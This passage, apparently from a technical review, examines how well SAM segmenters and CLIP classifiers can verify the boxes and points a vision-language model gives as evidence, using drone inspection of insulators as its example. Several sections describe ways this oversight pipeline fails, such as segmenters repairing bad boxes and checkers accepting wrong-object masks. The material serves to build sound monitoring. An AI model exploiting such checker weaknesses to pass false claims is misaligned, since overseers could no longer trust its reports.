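In *Looking Locally*, Traub and Butz (2026) added errors of a fixed size to correct boxes, rather than relying on the uncontrolled errors in boxes drawn by people. At a noise level of 10 percent, for example, they shifted the centre of the box in a random direction by 10 percent of its diagonal and made its sides 10 percent longer or shorter. They repeated this on objects from six datasets and gave every model the same noisy boxes.

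The table shows the mean IoU of the masks, in percent. The second column is a rough calculation of how much a noisy box overlaps the correct one, assuming the correct box is square. FLIP is the segmenter the paper introduces, and the table uses its largest version for box prompts.

| Noise level | IoU of the box | SAM-H | SAM2-L | FLIP-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 79.5 |
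| 2.5% | about 90 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 68.6 |
| 5% | about 80 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 56.4 |
| 10% | about 70 | 67.9 | 65.8 | 42.0 |
| 20% | about 50 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 26.3 |

SAM-H, the largest original SAM, loses only 1.4 points at 5 percent noise and 7.5 points at 10 percent, but it loses another 20 between 10 and 20 percent. Its results with boxes that people drew agree well with this. Those boxes have a mean IoU of at least 0.78, which corresponds to between 5 and 10 percent noise or less, and SAM-H loses 3.5 points on COCO when it uses them.

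The averages are much milder than the worst cases in BREPS because random noise seldom hits one of the holes in the heatmap. The averages are more useful for estimating how many claims a pipeline will judge correctly over a year. But a good average is less reassuring to an overseer checking a single photograph of a cracked insulator, since the box may be one that hits a hole.

A model that scores better with perfect boxes can still be more sensitive to errors in the box. FLIP is the most accurate model in the table when the box is perfect and the least accurate at 2.5 percent noise. Traub and Butz attribute this to its design. FLIP uses the box to select which parts of the image to process in detail, and it sets every pixel outside the box to zero. If the box cuts off the end of an insulator, FLIP cannot include that end in the mask, while SAM can because its masks are not confined to the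 box.

The same noise level also affects some shapes more than others. Suppose a horizontal insulator string has a tight box 200 pixels wide and 20 high. The diagonal is about 201 pixels, so 10 percent noise moves the centre by about 20 pixels. The box still covers most of the string if it shifts sideways, but misses it almost completely if it shifts upward. Noise is therefore likely to degrade the masks of long, thin objects, such as insulators and wires, more than the averages suggest.

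### Moved points

Moving a point can change the mask even when the point stays inside the same object. The most detailed comparison of moved points and boxes covered here is an early one, on the original SAM. In *Segment Anything Model for Medical Images?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with points at the centre of each target and with tight boxes, then moved or enlarged them at random by up to 30 pixels. The table shows how many points the masks' Dice scores fell, averaged over three runs.

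| Prompt | 0–10 pixels | 10–20 pixels | 20–30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 2.7 | 7.4 | 14.6 |
| Five points | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Ten points | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Box | 3.3 | 10.5 | 24.1 |
| Box and one point | 4.7 | 14.0 | 29.9 |

Extra points make the mask steadier, presumably because one misplaced point matters less when four others are in the right place. Shifting a box lowers the score more than shifting a single point by the same amount, but the box starts from a much higher score. With exact prompts, a single point gave a mean Dice of only 56 or 57 percent, depending on model size, and the box gave the best results of any prompt.

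The last row shows a risk in asking a reporting model for both a box and a point. Adding a point to an exact box made almost no difference, but when both were inaccurate, performance fell more than with the inaccurate box alone, because the point added a second source of error.

These pixel counts don't apply directly to a drone photograph. The software enlarges small medical images before SAM processes them, so a shift of 20 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide becomes 80 pixels in SAM's input. In a drone photograph 4,000 pixels wide, the same shift shrinks to about 5 pixels. The size of the shift relative to the object matters more. On a string 20 pixels wide, a central point can move only 10 pixels to either side before it leaves the string.

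Later work supports the general finding for points, though in less detail. *Foam Segmentation in Wastewater Treatment Plants* (2025) notes that moving a point slightly can significantly change SAM 2's output, and that points on different parts of the same object produce inconsistent masks. It describes a modified model, RP-SAM2, that moves the user's point to a better place before segmenting.

*Optimizing Prompt Strategies for SAM* (2024) compared points at the centre of tumours, points near their surface, and a combination of the two. For ovarian and breast tumours, the surface points and the combination gave significantly higher Dice than the centre points. For lung and kidney tumours, the location made no significant difference. A reporting model that points near the edge of an object may therefore do no harm, and sometimes helps, as long as the point stays on the object.

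Specialised segmenters can also depend heavily on the kind of prompt. *PGE-SAM* (2026) tested GleSAM, a version of SAM adapted to degraded images, on badly degraded pictures from the LVIS dataset. GleSAM's IoU was 28.2 percent with three random points on the object and 13.5 percent with a box. The paper attributes this gap to points-only training. In other tests a box usually works better than a few points, so a general rule about which prompt to request may fail for a retrained segmenter.

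### How these errors compare with a reporting model's

The boxes in these experiments come from people or from random noise. To apply the results, the overseer needs to know how far off the reporting model's boxes and points usually are. The common ways of scoring models don't measure this well.

For a square object, the common hit threshold of 0.5 IoU corresponds to roughly 20 percent noise, the level at which SAM-H's mean mask IoU falls from 75.4 to 47.4 percent. Even if two reporting models both have a hit rate of 90 percent, converting their boxes to masks would lose almost no accuracy for one whose boxes typically have an IoU of 0.9, but a great deal for one whose boxes typically have an IoU of 0.55. The overseer therefore needs the distribution of box IoUs, or at least the hit rate at a stricter threshold such as 0.8.

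Scores for points have a similar weakness. The rule in *PointRL* gives the same score to a point in the middle of an insulator and a point one pixel inside its edge, but the segmenter may return different masks for the two.

Even a model that locates objects perfectly has to round its coordinates. One step on the 0-to-1,000 scale of *Thinking with Visual Grounding* is almost exactly 1 pixel in the shrunken photograph that SAM receives, and in BREPS a change of that size sometimes altered the mask substantially. The rounding probably doesn't harm most boxes, but the reporting model can't place a box finely enough to be sure of avoiding the exceptions.

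A model's larger errors may be quite different from a person's. People who have just seen the target draw boxes that cluster around it, but a vision-language model may box the wrong insulator or the whole tower, and the box may fit that object perfectly. If a program reads coordinates on the 0-to-1,000 scale as pixels, every box in a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels will land in the left quarter and the top third.

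A model can also draw a tight box around the wrong object, an error that none of the noise levels above describes. The segmenter will then probably return an accurate mask of the wrong insulator. Li and colleagues' results on crops that miss the evidence suggest that such errors are not rare, although those crops were for zooming in, not for prompting a segmenter. The noise experiments therefore apply only when the reporting model has found the right object but drawn its box imprecisely.

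The most direct measurement would use the reporting model's own boxes on photographs that have reference masks. For each object, the researcher would run the segmenter once with the model's box and once with the tight box, then compare both masks with the reference. The average difference in accuracy, over the cases where the model found the right object, would show how much its imprecision degrades the masks. The researcher would probably have to repeat the measurement for each new reporting model or segmenter, since both the typical errors and the holes in the heatmap can change.

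### Repaired prompts

Box accuracy correlates weakly with mask quality. A nearly correct box can give a bad mask, for example when a shift of one pixel moves it into a hole in the heatmap. The overseer may then reject a true claim that the reporting model had supported well. The segmenter can also return the right object from an inaccurate point or box, which is then called a repaired prompt.

Suppose the reporting model's box for the fourth insulator is too far to the left, cutting off one end and including some sky. SAM may still outline the whole insulator, because it is the only obvious object there. Boxes like this one make up part of the broad good areas in the heatmaps. SAM-H also tolerates inaccurate boxes in the noise table. At 10 percent noise, a square box overlaps the correct one by only about 70 percent, yet SAM-H keeps 90 percent of the score it gets with clean boxes (67.9 out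 of 75.4).

SAM can also segment the intended object when the point narrowly misses it. A point 10 pixels outside a thin insulator may fall in the same cell of SAM's image grid as part of the insulator. The decoder could then plausibly segment the insulator even though the point was on the sky.

Some researchers build box correction into the segmenter. In *Robust Box Prompt based SAM for Medical Image Segmentation*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) added a small network that uses the image and the box to predict how far each side of the box should move. They trained it to turn randomly shifted boxes into the tight box. The network can repeat the correction up to five times, and another module adds points to help the segmenter exclude the background.

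Shifting a box can make the mask much less accurate. On MRI scans, MedSAM, a version of SAM trained on medical images, had a Dice score of 90.8 percent with tight boxes and 53.3 percent when the boxes were shifted by 20 to 30 percent. A newer model, RoBox-SAM, scored 91.1 percent with tight boxes and 85.4 percent with shifted ones. Correcting the boxes is not easy, however. In the same study, putting a separate detector in front of MedSAM to correct them lowered performance on three of the five types of image.

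A segmenter that corrects for a careless box is very useful to a doctor who can see the tumour and drew the box, because the doctor knows which object the box was for and can check the result. The overseer has only the mask, which doesn't show that the reporting model's box was wrong once the segmenter has corrected for it. A checker that accepts the mask therefore credits the model with a location that came partly from the segmenter.

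The correction can also move the box to the wrong object. RoBox-SAM's network receives the image and the box but not the reporting model's answer, and it learned from boxes that already overlapped their target with an IoU above 0.5. If a box lies halfway between a cracked insulator and an intact one, nothing in the input indicates which one the answer was about. A claim that the insulator is cracked will look well supported if the network moves the box to the cracked one and false if it moves the box to the intact one, even though the reporting model's box was equally bad in both cases.

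## Targets that the segmenter outlines badly

The segmenter outlines some targets badly even when the point or box is exact. SAM outlines a whole insulator against the sky well, but inspectors usually look for harder targets, such as cracks, rust stains or broken strands of wire. Most of the tests below take their prompts from reference masks, so a low score in those tests reflects the target and the segmenter rather than a misplaced prompt.

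### Thin and branching structures

SAM does very badly on dense networks of fine branches. Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models*, cite average IoUs of about 0.05 for retinal blood vessels and 0.2 for roads in satellite images, and their own experiments gave similar results. SAM's usual error is to fill the gaps between the branches, which makes the mask too large. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it treats the network as the surface texture of one solid object.

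They measure how tree-like an object is by the share of its pixels that lie near its edge, which they call the contour pixel rate:

CPR = |C| / |F|

The rate is the share of an object's pixels that lie within 4 pixels of the outside. It is about 0.15 for a solid square 100 pixels wide, 0.42 for an insulator string of 200 by 20 pixels, and 1 for a crack 4 pixels wide. SAM's image encoder divides the picture into square patches. Zhang and colleagues argue that if nearly every patch contains mostly edge, the encoder has too little of the object's interior to represent it as a single object.

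To test this, they filled branching shapes from vessel and road masks with uniform textures. The rank correlation between CPR and IoU on these images averaged −0.92 across SAM, SAM 2 and HQ-SAM, a version of SAM designed for thin structures. It averaged −0.79 on real and realistic images, excluding antennas and wires because their CPR varied too little. The correlation for wires alone was −0.22, so CPR would hardly help an overseer predict which wires in a drone photograph SAM will outline well.

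Density seems to matter more than thinness. SAM overfilled sparse thin shapes less than dense ones, so it may outline a single crack across a disc better than a web of fine cracks, although both have a CPR near 1.

More detailed prompts are unlikely to solve the problem. Outside the synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues already gave each model a tight box plus extra points, and scored the best of its candidate masks. Retraining SAM's mask decoder on up to 1,024 images raised the average IoU, but IoU still fell as CPR rose. They did not retrain the image encoder, which may be the source of the problem. Networks that other researchers trained from scratch for these kinds of object did not get sharply worse on tree-like ones. An electricity company with enough labelled pictures of cracks might therefore do better with its own network than with SAM.

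### Low contrast and blur

Zhang and colleagues also measured how easily an object's texture can be told apart from its surroundings. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish small windows on the object from windows just outside it, and used the classifier's accuracy as the score. Across their datasets, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with IoU.

The correlation was especially strong (0.82) on MOSE, a set of crowded videos in which the segmenters confused the target with nearby objects of similar texture. A row of identical insulators presents the same difficulty. The correlation was only 0.32 on videos of wild deer, often in poor light, so something other than texture must explain most of the variation there.

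Blur also reduces contrast, especially for narrow targets. Suppose the drone's motion smears each point of the photograph across 12 pixels. A crack 4 pixels wide that runs across the direction of motion keeps at most a third of its contrast (4/12), while an insulator 200 pixels wide loses contrast only near its edges. The IoU of 28.2 percent in the *PGE-SAM* test described earlier suggests how poor masks of degraded pictures can be, although that test does not separate blur from other kinds of damage.

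Deliberately altering an image can also make a segmenter fail, so an overseer who suspects tampering should not rely on error rates measured on ordinary photographs.

### Targets that depend on their surroundings

A shadow, lesion or defect exists only in relation to its surroundings, whereas a car is still a car against any background. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Inspiring the Next Generation of Segment Anything Models*, tested SAM and SAM 2 on 11 such context-dependent concepts in 33 datasets. They took the boxes from the reference masks. In a separate test, they simulated up to six clicks, each correcting an error in the previous mask.

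The table shows some of their results, in percent, for SAM 2 and the best specialised model in their comparison. Lower is better in the last two rows. The balanced error rate is the average of the share of target pixels that the mask misses and the share of background pixels that it wrongly includes.

| Target | Measure | SAM 2, box | SAM 2, clicks | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged objects (COD10K) | Weighted F-measure | 90.2 | 86.4 | 83.8 |
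| Lung infections | Dice | 89.3 | 68.7 | 43.2 |
| Skin lesions | Dice | 82.4 | 64.1 | 86.3 |
| Product defects (MVTec-AD) | Pixel average precision | 28.8 | 78.4 | 58.0 |
| Product defects (VisA) | Pixel average precision | 71.6 | 2.0 | 40.1 |
| Transparent objects | Balanced error rate | 6.9 | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Shadows (SBU) | Balanced error rate | 15.3 | 27.3 | 2.9 |

The comparison gives SAM 2 an advantage because the specialised models have to find the target themselves. When SAM 2 still does worse, as it does on shadows, its outlines must be poor.

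The difficulty with camouflaged objects is mostly in finding them. Without a prompt, SAM 2 scored only 26.0 percent on the same camouflage dataset. *SeamCam* (2026), which measures how well animals blend into their surroundings, tested a detector that searches for a named category. The detector gave high confidence scores to two animals that were partly hidden but distinct, and low scores to two that were in full view but camouflaged. If the reporting model has put an accurate box around a camouflaged object, SAM 2 can probably outline it.

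Shadows are hard to segment even with an exact box. Their edges come from the lighting rather than a material boundary, and Zhao and colleagues found that both versions of SAM often overshot or missed them.

The defect results are the closest to the cracked insulator case, and they don't show that one kind of prompt is generally better. Clicks worked far better than a box on MVTec-AD, but on VisA, another set of product photographs, the box scored 71.6 percent and the clicks scored 2.0 percent. An overseer would therefore have to test both kinds of prompt on pictures of the actual equipment.

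### Small parts of larger objects

Zhao and colleagues' battery test shows that SAM can do very badly on tiny parts. The task was to mark the ends of the plates inside a battery in an X-ray image, and one measure was whether the number of plates was correct. On the easiest of three image sets, SAM's accuracy on this measure was 14.7 percent and SAM 2's was 12.8 percent, even though both received boxes derived from the reference masks. A specialised model reached 95.4 percent.

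The plate ends are very small and contrast little with the background. A fine crack in a large photograph has both problems, so asking the reporting model for a tighter box may not be enough. A better option is to crop the photograph around the box before segmenting. Cropping a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 400 makes the crack take up ten times as much of the width of SAM's input. But cropping can't restore detail that the camera didn't record, and it removes some of the context that shows what the crack is in.

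### Medical and surgical images

On medical images, a box is usually much more reliable than clicks. With SAM 2, boxes scored about 21 Dice points higher than clicks for lung infections and 18 points higher for skin lesions, even though each click corrected a known error. The gap was smaller for bowel polyps, where boxes scored 92.7 percent and clicks 86.2 percent.

SAM 3 improves on these results in most tests. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) compared it with SAM 2 on 13 lesion datasets, using tight boxes, and SAM 3 had the higher Dice on 10. *More than Segmentation* (Dong et al., 2025) tested SAM 3 on surgical instruments. On still images, boxes consistently gave better masks than a single central point. With one point, SAM 3 was slightly worse than SAM 2 on the EndoVis17 images.

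Phrases work less well as prompts in specialist fields. *MedSAM3* (2025) reports uneven results when SAM 3 is prompted with only a medical term, and attributes them partly to the model's limited sensitivity to medical concepts. Adding a box brought the Dice scores close to those of conventional supervised models, and sometimes above them. Dong and colleagues similarly conclude that SAM 3 has not learned enough about surgery to use instrument names well.

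This weakens the earlier idea of checking the reporting model's point against a mask that SAM 3 makes from a phrase. If SAM 3 doesn't know the term, the mask may be wrong even when the point is right. Adding the reporting model's box would probably improve the mask, but the mask would then depend on the evidence it is meant to check.

### Evidence that is not an object

Some claims have no object for a mask to cover. Examples are "the cap is rust-coloured", "a branch touches the wire" and "there are no cracks". Chen and colleagues had to deal with many such concepts in VIGOR. They sorted 3,011 concepts into four levels:

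- primitive concepts, such as colours, edges and curves
- intermediate concepts, such as textures, materials and shapes
- objects and their parts
- scene concepts, meaning actions and spatial relations

For concepts without an existing annotation, several tools proposed masks and a panel of models chose among them. Some of the tools were segmenters, including SAM 3 and Grounded-SAM, which finds a named thing and then outlines it. Others used attention to mark the parts of the image that a vision-language model associates most strongly with the concept's name.

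VIGOR's panel chose attention-based masks more often for primitive concepts and segmenter masks more often for intermediate concepts and objects. For scene concepts it mostly chose masks from Grounded-SAM. These choices show only which proposal was best, not whether it was accurate, and VIGOR accepts coarse regions as long as they contain the evidence. The tools also worked from the concept's name, so the result does not directly measure how well a segmenter turns a point or box into a region.

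**Colour.** SAM mostly learned to outline objects and their parts, so a point on a rust stain may give a mask of the whole steel cap. A checker that looks for rust would find it in that mask as well as in a mask of the stain alone. An attention map can follow a patch of colour without needing an object around it, but its edges are vague. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6 for attention maps, compared with 0.3 for segmenters, to remove weak, scattered activity.

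**Texture.** In *TextureSAM* (2025), Cohen, Meivar and colleagues ran SAM 2 on 256 natural images in which the reference regions follow changes in texture. SAM 2 segmented each image automatically, without a point or box from a user. Its mean IoU was 0.26, compared with 0.47 for a version they retrained on altered textures. When they merged the pieces that overlapped a reference region, SAM 2's score rose to 0.44, and with a denser grid of points and a looser filter it reached 0.75. SAM 2 can evidently cover much of a textured region but tends to split it up. A checker that receives one piece of a corroded surface could confirm the corrosion without showing how far it extends.

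Cohen and colleagues conclude that SAM 2 is biased towards shape, whereas Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAM relies mainly on texture. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. SAM seems to need a difference in texture to separate an object from its background, but it may still split a textured area that isn't shaped like an object.

For some spatial relations, Chen and colleagues built a mask from the boxes of the two things involved. A mask that covers both a branch and a wire looks much the same whether or not they touch. Such masks can also be large. A random point landed inside the correct region 17.3 percent of the time for scene concepts and 4.9 percent for objects, so a point inside a scene mask is weaker evidence. It would be better to ask the reporting model for one point on the branch and another on the wire, and segment each separately. A program could then test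 whether the two masks touch. This test can still give the wrong answer, because a branch several metres behind the wire may appear to touch it in a photograph.

**Actions.** If the claim is that a worker is climbing a tower, the segmenter can outline the worker, and the mask may show the posture. But the checker also needs to see the tower, because a cutout of the worker alone could equally show someone climbing a ladder. An overlay keeps the tower in view.

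**Absences.** The claim that no insulator is cracked gives the segmenter nothing to outline, and VIGOR's four levels do not include absences. The reporting model could instead mark every insulator it inspected. The segmenter would outline each one, and the checker would look for cracks in each mask. This supports the claim only if the list of insulators is complete. If the reporting model omits a sixth insulator that is cracked, the checker will correctly find no cracks in the other five, but the claim will still be false.

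### Clean boundaries around the wrong region

If a point lands on the wrong insulator, SAM can outline that insulator as neatly as the right one, because SAM follows visible edges and both insulators have them.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much SAM depends on contrast. They cut 484 objects out of photographs, filled in the background and put the objects back, some unchanged and some with their shapes heavily distorted. They then applied an artificial texture to the pictures at eight strengths, which made object and background increasingly alike. SAM's IoU fell as the texture became stronger. But SAM did better on the distorted objects than on the unchanged ones, probably because the distortion made them stand out more from the background.

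A checker that rewards clean boundaries could therefore favour false claims. Suppose a model places 50 points correctly on fine cracks and 50 wrongly on intact insulators. If 10 of the crack masks and 45 of the insulator masks have clean edges, a rule that accepts every clean mask would accept 55 claims, 45 of them false.

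## Classifiers that label the masked region

A clean mask may cover the wrong insulator, so the checker has to determine what the mask contains. The simplest method is to cut out the masked region, give it to an image classifier, and compare the label with the reporting model's claim. If the model claims the region shows an insulator and the label is "bird", the checker rejects the claim.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a common classifier for this job. It can score any list of labels the user writes, whereas an ordinary classifier can return only the labels in its training set.

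### How CLIP scores a label

OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million images with their accompanying text. Each encoder outputs a vector, and training moves an image's vector closer to the vector of its own text. To use CLIP as a checker, a program writes each label as a short phrase, such as "a photo of an insulator". The text encoder turns phrase k into a vector tₖ, and the image encoder turns the cutout into a vector v.

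The program then calculates the cosine similarity σ(v, tₖ), which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP*, write it as

pₖ = exp(σ(v, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σ(v, tⱼ)/τ)

where τ is a small number called the temperature. Suppose that τ is 0.01 and the similarities are 0.27 for "insulator", 0.24 for "bird" and 0.22 for "steel tower". Dividing by τ gives 27, 24 and 22, and the softmax turns these into probabilities of 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 percent. A difference of 0.03 in similarity is enough to make one label twenty times as probable as another.

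The overseer can fix the label list in advance, so that CLIP receives the same words whatever the reporting model claims. The wording of a misleading claim then can't influence the label.

### Ways to present the region

CLIP takes a rectangular image, often 224 by 224 pixels, so the program needs a rule for handling the pixels outside the mask. Liang and colleagues crop the photograph to a tight box around the mask, set the background pixels to black and resize the result. Other options are to blur the background, leave the crop unchanged, draw an outline on the full photograph, or give the mask to a modified CLIP as an extra input.

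Lüddecke and Ecker (2021), in *Image Segmentation Using Text and Image Prompts*, measured how much each presentation raised CLIP's probability for the name of a target object in 1,600 photographs. The competing labels were the names of other objects in the same photograph. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Visual Prompting*, compared 15 presentations on object names, part names, and descriptions such as "elephant on the left". Both studies used reference masks. The table shows the gain in percentage points from the first study and accuracy in percent from the second.

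| Presentation | Gain for target's name | Objects (COCO) | Parts (PACO) | Descriptions (RefCOCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black background | 23.4 | – | – | – |
| Blurred background | 13.2 | 67.8 | 43.3 | 52.8 |
| Plain crop | 13.6 | 70.9 | 38.5 | 35.2 |
| Drawn outline | 2.3 | 47.3 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Colour over the object | – | 41.1 | 43.7 | 29.9 |

A **black background** removes every competing object, which probably explains the large gain in the first column, where the competing labels named those objects. Combining a crop with a dimmed and blurred background did no better (23.5 points). However, a black background also removes the surroundings and gives CLIP an image unlike the photographs in its training data.

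**Plain crop.** A crop enlarges the object and keeps a little of its surroundings. It gave the best result for naming whole objects, but it also keeps any neighbours inside the box. On ADE20K, a dataset of fully labelled scenes, Liang and colleagues measured a mean IoU of 13.8 percent with plain crops and 20.1 percent with the background blacked out. The two results may differ because ADE20K also labels surfaces such as floors, and a box around a floor contains the furniture too. A box around a diagonal insulator string has a similar problem, because it contains mostly sky or steel.

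**Blurring the background** keeps the rough layout of the scene, so CLIP can still use words such as "left". Yang and colleagues suggest that blurring suits CLIP because many web photographs have a sharp subject against a blurred background. It came first or a close second in all three columns of their results, so it is a reasonable default, though it can hide the detail that identifies the surroundings.

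Drawing an outline around the region preserves the rest of the photograph, but CLIP may still label something outside it. Markers can still work well for small parts. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) gave CLIP the names and locations of a bird's body parts and had it match them. With a red circle at each location, CLIP matched 58.2 percent of the names correctly, compared with 25.5 percent with crops. The smallest CLIP model matched only 19.1 percent with circles.

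The marker can also change the label. When Shtedritski and colleagues drew red circles around people, the share that one large CLIP model labelled as criminals rose from 29.8 to 47.9 percent. They suspect that the training data contained police footage and missing-person reports with circled people. Inspectors often circle damage in their reports, so a red circle could plausibly make a model more likely to label an intact insulator "cracked insulator".

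### The mask as an extra channel

*Alpha-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) adds a fourth channel containing the mask to the image's red, green and blue channels, leaving the photograph unchanged. The new channel's weights start at zero, so the model initially ignores the mask. The model is then trained on millions of regions with matching text.

Sun and colleagues tested the model on ImageNet-S, which has 919 classes and a reference mask for the main object in each image. The table shows the percentage of top labels that were correct.

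| Classifier | Region information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 73.5 |
| Original CLIP | Red circle | 73.4 |
| Mask-adapted CLIP | Background removed | 63.5 |
| Alpha-CLIP | Whole image marked as region | 73.4 |
| Alpha-CLIP | Box | 75.6 |
| Alpha-CLIP | Mask | 77.4 |

The mask adds about four points, and a box keeps more than half of that gain. The first row matters more for the overseer, because it shows that the original CLIP is right 73.5 percent of the time without any mask. The main object usually determines the label of the whole image, so a checker could do well on this test while ignoring the region. In the drone photograph, it might return "insulator" for a mask of the sky beside one. The overseer should test the checker on photographs that contain several different objects and confirm that the label changes when the mask moves.

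Alpha-CLIP is also less independent of the segmenter than the original CLIP is. Sun and colleagues made its training masks by running SAM on boxes that already had text. If SAM often includes part of the tower in masks of insulators, Alpha-CLIP may have learned to accept such masks.

*Open-Vocabulary Camouflaged Object Segmentation with Cascaded Vision Language Models* (2025) still uses this approach, classifying camouflaged objects with a modified Alpha-CLIP. *FALIP* (2024) avoids the extra training and leaves the photograph unchanged by increasing the attention CLIP's image encoder gives to the region. This requires care, since Lüddecke and Ecker lost 14.4 points when they restricted all attention in CLIP to the masked area.

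### Blank pixels

CLIP was trained on natural photographs, which rarely contain an object surrounded by pure black. Its image encoder divides the picture into square patches. A completely black patch becomes what Liang and colleagues call a "zero token", which carries no information and does not occur in natural images.

Two tests on ADE20K separated mask errors from labeling errors. With perfect masks and the original CLIP as classifier, the mean IoU was 20.1 percent. With imperfect masks from a segmenter and the correct label for each mask, it was 66.5 percent. The classifier was therefore the weaker step, although the tests don't show how much of its error came from the blank pixels rather than the missing context or the 150 similar labels.

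Liang and colleagues then trained CLIP on 440,000 masked regions, each paired with a noun from the photograph's caption. They also replaced the zero tokens with learned vectors. With CLIP's labels alone, the mean IoU on imperfect masks rose from 14.3 to 25.1 percent. When they trained on precise annotations with only 171 categories, the system's score on a test with 847 categories fell from 7.3 to 5.3 percent. An electricity company that retrains CLIP on a few kinds of damage could similarly make it worse at recognising everything else a stray point might hit.

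*Seg2Grasp* (2026), a robot that picks objects out of bins, still uses a version of CLIP retrained for masked images because the original does less well on images with large blank areas. *Mitigating Objectness Bias and Region-to-Text Misalignment for Open-Vocabulary Panoptic Segmentation* (2026) reports that even a retrained CLIP classified masks better, by about 14 percent in relative terms, when its predictions were combined with the segmenter's own class predictions. SAM doesn't predict classes from a point or box, so the overseer can't combine predictions this way. Doing so would also make the checker depend more on the segmenter.

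The fill colour can also suggest a wrong label. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) covered objects in photographs and gave the masked images to ResNet-50, an older image classifier. When the fill was black, it often labelled prairie grouse as black grouse. A black background could similarly make a cutout of a pale insulator look like a photograph taken at night.

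### Missing context

Some things are hard to identify without their surroundings. *Learning Mask-aware CLIP Representations for Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2023) shows examples in which the original CLIP labels a horse and a cat correctly but fails on accurate masks of the background, possibly because context is missing. Similarly, a patch of grey ceramic on a black background could be an insulator disc, a plate or a piece of pipe, because the cutout removes the wire and tower that would identify it as an insulator.

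Cracks are also hard to crop at the right scale. If the mask covers only the crack, a tight cutout shows a thin dark line without the surrounding ceramic that helps identify it as a crack. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) notes that small crops also blur when they are enlarged to CLIP's input size. If the mask covers a whole string of discs 1,000 pixels long, the program shrinks it to 224 pixels, and a crack 4 pixels wide becomes less than 1 pixel wide. A crop of the single cracked disc, with a margin around it, probably works better than either.

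If the context is kept, CLIP may base its label on the background. *FVG-PT* (2026) shows examples in which CLIP's attention moves away from the main object when it gives the wrong label. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compares a map of the pixels that influenced CLIP's label with masks from GroundedSAM, to separate errors driven by the foreground from those driven by the background. An overseer's program could make the same comparison with the mask it is checking, and discount a label that came mainly from pixels outside that mask.

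### Labels suggested by the outline

The outline of a cutout can affect how a classifier labels it. If SAM produces a mask shaped like a row of discs, CLIP might return "insulator" because of the outline, whatever the pixels inside look like. The label would then match the shape of the mask without independently confirming what is in the region.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested for a related effect. They took photographs that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly and covered the object exactly with black or grey, leaving a hole in its shape. As a control, they cut the mask into four pieces and moved each piece to the opposite corner. This kept the covered area the same but made the shape unrecognisable and usually exposed parts of the object. Accuracy should therefore be much higher with the rearranged mask.

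For sunglasses and obelisks, the difference was much smaller with black or grey fill than with a method that prevents the network from processing the covered area. In some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy could be higher when the object was completely hidden than with the broken mask. The network was evidently using the shape of the covered area. Colour may have contributed, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. Training it on images with grey patches made it more accurate overall, but it still relied on shape for some classes.

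This experiment hid the object, but a checker's cutout shows it, and ResNet-50 works differently from CLIP. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether CLIP labels cutouts by their outlines, so the size of the effect for this kind of checker is unknown.

An overseer's program can test the label by filling the mask with flat grey and running CLIP on the silhouette. If CLIP still assigns "insulator" a high probability, the pixels inside the mask may have contributed little to the original label. The label could still be correct, because SAM's outline normally follows real edges in the photograph. But an insulator's outline is the same whether or not it is cracked. Relying on the outline is even riskier when the mask is of a crack, because the thin shadow of a wire across a disc has much the same shape.

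Blurring the background softens the edge of the cutout and may reduce this effect. Alpha-CLIP's extra channel may not help, because it gives the classifier the shape of the mask directly.

### When no label fits

CLIP's softmax probabilities always add up to 1, even if none of the labels is right. Suppose the point lands on the drone's own rotor blade, which isn't on the list, and the three similarities in the earlier example each fall by 0.1, to 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12. The differences between them are unchanged, so "insulator" still gets 94.6 percent. The probability measures how well a label fits compared with the others on the list, so it can be high even when the label fits badly.

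The program can require a minimum similarity as well as a high probability, with a threshold set on photographs of the same equipment. *A Training-Free Framework for Open-Vocabulary Image Segmentation and Recognition* (Dai and Chen, 2025) instead adds the label "something else". This lets CLIP reject the other labels, but the vector for those two words may not be close to the vectors of rotor blades, clouds and everything else the list omits.

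The choice of alternative labels can decide the result. If the list contains "cracked insulator", "bird" and "steel tower", an intact insulator will probably get "cracked insulator", because it is the only insulator label. The list also needs "intact insulator" and things likely to be mistaken for a crack, such as "insulator with a shadow on it". Even then, the overseer should measure whether CLIP can separate these labels, since a crack changes very little of the image.

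A long list of labels can also lower accuracy. Liang and colleagues' best system had a mean IoU of 29.6 percent on ADE20K with 150 categories and 9.0 percent with 847. The labels can overlap too. In one of their examples, the system returned "skyscraper" where the reference label was "building", which the benchmark counts as an error. A checker that requires an exact match would likewise reject a true claim, so the program should group labels that support the same claim.

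A classifier's list of object names has no label for a mask that covers too much or too little. *Learning Mask-aware CLIP Representations for Zero-Shot Segmentation* shows the original CLIP labelling a mask of a cat and some background as "cat" and a mask of part of a horse as "horse", with higher scores than it gave accurate masks of the same animals. A mask that covers an insulator and some of the tower could likewise get "insulator" with a high probability, so the overseer can't use CLIP's score to choose between SAM's three candidate masks. A vision-language model that answers in words can at least describe the mask as including part of the tower.

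## Vision-language models that accept or reject a mask

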